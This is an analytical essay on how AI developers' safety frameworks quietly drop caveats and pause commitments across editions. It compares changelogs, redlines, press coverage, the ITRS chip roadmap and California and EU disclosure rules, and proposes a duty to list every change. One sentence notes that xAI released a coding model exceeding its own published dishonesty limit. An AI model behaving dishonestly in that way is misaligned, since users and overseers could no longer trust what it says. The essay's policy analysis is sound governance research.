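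Share prices barely moved when the changed reports came out, then fell over the following months. The researchers concluded that investors hadn't noticed the changes. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't observe investors reading the reports, and 22 percent is the best result from many ways of analysing the data. Trading strategies also tend to earn less after they are published. The finding is still striking, because investors had money at stake and could download both versions for free.

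Readers of safety frameworks have less to gain from comparing editions, so they probably miss at least as much. The finding about bad news applies less well to frameworks. Companies add commitments as well as remove them, so a changed framework isn't necessarily a worse one.

The study's method can also miss important changes, because it measures how much text changed and small edits can matter most. Anthropic went from saying it "may imminently meet" its threshold to saying it had met it, in a filing of about 240,000 words. If that change had taken 30 words, it would make up about 0.01 percent of the document.

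### What regulators read

The framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators restores persuasion to the list of risks but omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model. Investors also get a longer list of risks and a weaker stopping rule. The law may explain both differences. European rules require developers to address harmful manipulation, and a company has reason to avoid promising to halt in a document that an authority can enforce. Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use of its models is consistent with that motive. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI wrote its two frameworks 13 months apart.

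### What the press passes on

Most people learn about a company's plans from the news, so a caveat reaches them only if both the announcement and the article include it. The best research on this is about health journalism.

Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories went further than the papers.

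| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

An observational study found that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was already in universities' press releases. Exaggerated releases didn't get significantly more coverage. The study can't show how much the releases caused exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may each be tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

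Adams and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial, *Claims of Causality in Health News*, with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They assigned each release to one of four groups: headlines and main claims matched to the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both changes, or neither. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

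The statement about causality appeared in 15 percent of the stories when the researchers had assigned it to the release, and in 10 percent when they hadn't. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Press officers also didn't always follow the assignment, and many in the comparison groups started writing more cautiously on their own. When the researchers instead compared releases by what they actually contained, the figures were 20 percent with the statement and zero without it. That difference is large, but this comparison wasn't randomized, since the press officers had chosen which releases to make cautious.

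The trial found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. About 53 percent of the releases assigned a caveat made the news, against 56 percent of the others. But even when a release contained the caveat, four out of five stories left it out.

#### From health news to AI policies

Part of this probably applies to AI. Reporters on any subject work quickly from announcements, and companies often describe their weakened commitments vaguely. A reporter who relied on Google DeepMind's word "sharpened" would have had no reason to tell readers that the company had removed numbers from its thresholds. But nobody seems to have scored news stories about safety frameworks against the frameworks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

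The press may treat AI warnings differently from health caveats, because a caveat makes a story duller while a warning about human extinction makes the headline. Coverage of Anthropic's filing led with the end of humanity. Rijo's article on the filing's first amendment led with the quarterly loss, and it reached the research threshold, the item with consequences under Anthropic's policy, after the revenue and the computing bills. The press may therefore amplify AI companies' warnings and leave out their failure conditions, which take longer to explain.

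A company also has more at stake than a university. The trial measured lost coverage, but a company might worry more about losing customers or being sued. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Securities law could therefore encourage warnings in the prospectus and discourage them elsewhere. Anthropic's leaders kept publishing alarming essays during the offering, so any effect on them was limited.

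Sometimes the law fully explains why a document omits risks. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The notice gave a few facts about the offering and mentioned no dangers from AI. It cited an SEC rule that lets companies give only basic information at that stage, so the omission is not evidence of what Anthropic believed.

### Which effects are established

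The texts from Microsoft and Anthropic show that a company can describe AI risk differently to different readers at nearly the same time. American law gives companies a clear reason to give investors long lists of warnings, and the health studies make it very likely that news stories take their slant from the announcements they are based on.

It is plausible, but not established, that companies weaken their failure conditions because they expect investors or regulators to read them. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause eight months before it filed to go public, so the prospectus can't have caused that change, though plans for an offering might have contributed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that law firms were already working on an offering for OpenAI, whose framework still contains a duty to halt. If OpenAI's prospectus describes that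 duty as something the company "may" do, the case for an audience effect will be considerably stronger.

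## Institutional memory: changelogs, fixed formats and disclosure law

A company can also lose a caveat because its staff no longer know why it was added, without any commercial pressure or new lesson about risk. Suppose a lawyer adds a warning to a safety framework after a bad test result, then leaves the company. Two years later, a new editor who doesn't know the reason for the warning cuts it to shorten the page. A colleague then writes a changelog that covers only the changes the team meant to make, so the removal isn't recorded.

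### Forgetting or keeping up appearances

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a much worse failure of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* took off at 36°F in January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

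Many people blamed the Challenger disaster on pressure to keep to the launch schedule. According to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, Vaughan looked beyond that explanation and found that knowledge had dispersed into silos within NASA. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. In a large organization, each specialist sees one part of the work and reports lose detail on their way up, so nobody sees how far the whole has drifted from its original rules, even if nobody hides anything. People also get used to the drift. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how the agency came to treat damage to the seals as normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

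In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, and keep those structures only loosely connected to the work. This is called *decoupling*. For example, a company might publish an ethics policy that reassures its customers while its sales staff carry on as before.

Zhu uses the two theories, structural secrecy and decoupling, to interpret the silent changes in safety frameworks. If structural secrecy is the cause, changelogs should omit changes their writers didn't notice, whether those changes weakened or strengthened a commitment. If decoupling is the cause, companies should disclose less about changes that make them look bad. Companies failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, which Zhu takes as evidence for decoupling.

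Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings, but this gap explains only a small part of the silence. If they had disclosed their 187 weakenings at the same rate as their strengthenings, about 97 would have been silent instead of 130. The difference of 33 is 13 percent of all 252 silent changes. Companies also failed to identify 62 percent of the commitments they added, which a desire to look good would not explain. Structural secrecy probably accounts for most of the silence.

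Accidents might explain some of the gap between how often changelogs report tightened rules and how often they report loosened ones. A company can easily loosen a rule by accident when it shortens a paragraph or merges two lists. It rarely tightens one by accident, so someone usually remembers the change and can tell the person writing the changelog. Zhu similarly allows that changelog writers may simply be promoting the new measures they worked on.

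Changelogs are also a rather indirect test of decoupling, which is mainly about the gap between what a company presents publicly and what it does, because a framework and its changelog are both public. A better example is xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's published dishonesty limit.

### Departures and dissolved teams

If organizations drop caveats partly because they forget them, caveats should disappear after the people who cared about them leave. OpenAI lost many such people between the two editions of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both its leaders resigned. In July it moved Aleksander Madry, who had led the Preparedness team, to other work. In October it disbanded a team that advised on readiness for AGI. The second edition, published in April 2025,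 omitted the promise of independent audits and the warning that OpenAI's list of risks was almost certainly incomplete, and its changelog mentioned neither omission.

The order of events is consistent with a link between the departures and the removed sentences, but this is weak evidence because a fast-growing company will have departures in any 16-month period. To establish a link, one would need to know who wrote the sentences, who cut them, and whether the person who cut them knew why they were there, but companies don't publish their drafting records.

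AI Productivity reported that when Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Anthropic also softened its pause commitment in that edition, and Zhu found nothing in the company's account that identified the change. Both men were co-founders, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so the company could hardly have forgotten what the first edition said.

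Forgetting is an even weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pause in 2026. Holden Karnofsky and Kaplan both defended the decision in public and knew what the company was giving up. Forgetting more plausibly explains small omissions, such as the list of capabilities needing investigation, which disappeared in the same edition without comment.

### A roadmap that kept its warnings

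The semiconductor industry preserved its warnings through changes in staff and plans by color-coding the targets in its roadmaps. From the late 1990s, industry groups from five regions jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which listed targets for future chips in tables and colored each one by how close engineers were to meeting it. In ITRS's *Interconnect* (2001), the chapter on chip wiring, white meant that manufacturable solutions existed and companies were optimizing them, yellow meant that solutions were known, and red meant that "Manufacturable Solutions are NOT Known". That edition's executive summary noted that most red areas lay within a five-year reach.

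One of the hardest targets concerned the insulator between a chip's wires. The capacitance between neighboring wires is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, *k*. Signal delay is roughly proportional to resistance times capacitance, so halving *k* about halves the delay in a wire of the same shape. The traditional insulator, silicon dioxide, has a *k* of about 4. The industry wanted about 2, but nobody knew how to manufacture chips with such a material. To get much below 2.5, engineers had to fill the insulator with tiny pores, which made it fragile.

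Monnig (2003), in *Interconnects, an Overview and Critical Review*, tracked the target under the heading "Roadmap 'creep'". Kenneth Monnig worked at an industry research consortium and put the dates from five editions side by side. (The 1997 edition was the roadmap's American predecessor.)

| Edition | When an insulator with *k* of about 2.0 was due | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About 2003 | 6 |
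| 1998 update | About 2002 | 4 |
| 1999 | 2006 | 7 |
| 2000 update | 2006 or later | 6 or more |
| 2001 | About 2012 | 11 |

In four years the date slipped by nine. The targets for a fixed year show the same retreat. The 1999 edition called for an effective *k* of 1.6 to 2.2 in 2005, and the 2001 edition relaxed this to between 2.6 and 3.1. (Effective *k* covers the whole insulating stack, including the protective layers, and is usually higher than that of the main material alone.)

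The 2001 chapter said in its opening pages that the lowering of *k* was "now firmly on track", but disclosed a few pages later that the new edition had "less aggressive scaling" of the insulator because it was difficult to build chips with it. Someone who read only the opening would have been misled. But the numbers were in the same row of the same table as in the previous edition, so anyone with both editions could find the change in a minute.

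Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2003 edition relaxed the targets again. According to JEITA, a Japanese industry association whose members worked on the roadmap, the targets moved back about three years compared with 2002 because they were recalculated using materials that companies could realistically develop. A NASA report on the new insulators had counted three earlier delays and predicted another. A decade later, ITRS's *Interconnect Summary* (2013) changed the schedule once more because of "little progress in materials". It now listed air gaps, empty spaces between the wires, as a possible solution for values below 2.0. By 2013 the industry had postponed the target for at least a decade without meeting it or dropping it.

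The fixed rows and published numbers were more useful than the colors, because they let Monnig measure the slippage. The colors alone would not have preserved the warning. Relaxing a target far enough can turn a red cell yellow or white even though engineers have made no progress. The legend also changed, so that the middle color went from meaning that people were pursuing a solution in 1999 to meaning that they knew of one in 2001.

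An AI company could publish its thresholds in a similar table, with a row for each danger and columns for the measurement that triggers action, the required safeguards and whether anyone knows how to build them. OpenAI's missing standard for Critical safeguards would have been a red cell from 2023 onward. But AI companies have different incentives from chipmakers. Suppliers and researchers could see from a red cell in the chip roadmap where a solution would be valuable, and no chipmaker had promised to stop work until someone found it, whereas a red cell next to an AI company's pause commitment would be an argument for stopping.

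### Redlines, changelogs and posts

AI companies report their revisions in several ways. The table shows how each would describe DeepMind's removal of "2x" and the years 2020 to 2024 from its research threshold. Only the wording for the narrative post is real.

| Form of account | Revisions (of 19) | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Nothing |
| Narrative post | 4 | "We sharpened our definitions" |
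| Itemized changelog | 6 | "Revised the research threshold" |
| Redline | 5 | The old words crossed out beside the new ones |
| Full list of changes, as Zhu proposes | 0 | "Research threshold: example multiple and base years removed. Weaker." |

Itemized changelogs were only slightly more informative than narrative posts. On the strict reading, 61 percent of changes were silent in revisions with changelogs and 70 percent in those with posts. Zhu tested this gap by relabeling the eight revisions in all 56 possible ways, with three counted as narrative and five as itemized. Thirteen percent of the relabelings produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

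Longer changelogs aren't much more complete either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but omitted 67 percent of the changes. DeepMind's list for version 3.1 had 358 words and omitted 48 percent, the smallest share of the eight.

Zhu thinks the number of separate items matters more, since accounts with more items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But a company that makes more changes needs more items. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13. Microsoft and OpenAI both published one item for every 3.5 changes, yet Microsoft left 86 percent of its changes unmentioned and OpenAI 57 percent, so the content of the items probably matters more than their number.

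The case for redlines is stronger, though it rests on one example. In April 2026, Anthropic described version 3.1 of its policy as two clarifications plus "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity". The redline shows the one material change that neither this note nor the changelog mentioned, which affects when a model used only inside the company must appear in a Risk Report. But Anthropic did not state, in the redline or anything else it published, whether two of the edition's five material changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

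Anthropic published redlines for version 2.2 and for every edition from 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0, the largest revision. A redline of 3.0 would have been of limited use, because a redline of a complete rewrite is mostly one long deletion followed by one long insertion and doesn't show which new sentence replaces which old one. A table matching old commitments to new ones would have shown this. In version 2.0, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, but the changelog entry for version 3.0 didn't list the changes.

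### Anthropic's compliance framework

Some of what Anthropic removed from its policy in version 3.0 still appears in a different document. The older policy included plans for security audits, with independent checks of the company's threat models and testing by well-known outside experts. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a shorter passage saying that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of the rewrite doesn't connect the two, so readers could easily think the audits had gone if they saw only the policy, or not know that the promise used to be more detailed if they saw only the framework.

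Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025 to meet California's new law, SB 53. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", even if models become more capable or competition intensifies. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

Anthropic has since revised the compliance framework three times, in March, June and July 2026. The current edition has an itemized changelog, and its entry for March reads in part "Revised risk tiers in Section 2.4 across all four systemic risk categories". But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosted them. Without the old tiers, the public can't tell whether the new ones are stricter.

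The July change can still be traced. According to the changelog, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research to align with version 3.4 of its scaling policy, which is public and has a redline. Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. The voluntary policy is therefore currently a better record of the change than the document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law. Anthropic may have withdrawn superseded texts for an innocent reason, such as avoiding confusion about which edition applies, but it keeps every edition of its scaling policy online and clearly labelled.

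### What the law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a more ambitious bill. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

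The EU's Code of Practice requires more. Companies that sign it must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. METR (2025) published a template framework that covers both sets of rules, including a changelog section.

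Neither duty requires a company to identify each change. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a rewrite of its scaling policy along with a long explanation, which contained no hint of nearly a third of the material changes. This would probably still have satisfied SB 53's revision duty if the duty had applied to the policy. A company that keeps its strongest promises in a voluntary policy and its legal duties in a separate document, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, may not have to justify changes to the promises at all.

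SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so companies initially decide which changes count. California's attorney general can sue for violations, but a late or thin justification would be a low-profile first case. The November version of Zhu's study mentions no enforcement of either revision duty, though it wasn't designed to look for any.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form readers can check against the text. Zhu would also accept a redline, but that seems too lenient, since a redline doesn't label changes as stronger or weaker.

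The work would be modest. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries, which at two hours each is 172 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Most revisions are much smaller. The definitions also seem workable, because Zhu's coders disagreed mainly about whether a company had announced a change. Nobody would need to judge that under this duty.

The legal drawbacks could be larger. If a company labels one of its own changes "weaker", anyone who later sues it can quote that label, so its lawyers may advise it to make fewer specific commitments or to argue that a change is immaterial. Companies would also have to label mixed changes, and would probably choose the flattering label. A long list can also hide the one change that matters, so listing changes to failure conditions first would help.

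How well the duty would work depends on why companies leave out earlier warnings and commitments. If they mostly forget, the duty would make someone check the old commitments one by one before publication, notice what is missing and ask whether to restore it, so some caveats would survive that would otherwise have disappeared. If companies mostly want to look good, they will list each loss as required but describe it as favorably as they can. Readers could catch this only if the old edition remained available. A rule that companies keep superseded editions online would cost almost nothing, and California could adopt it whether or not it requires a list. The AI Office already receives each update from the companies that sign the EU's code, so it should be able to compare editions that the public can no longer see.
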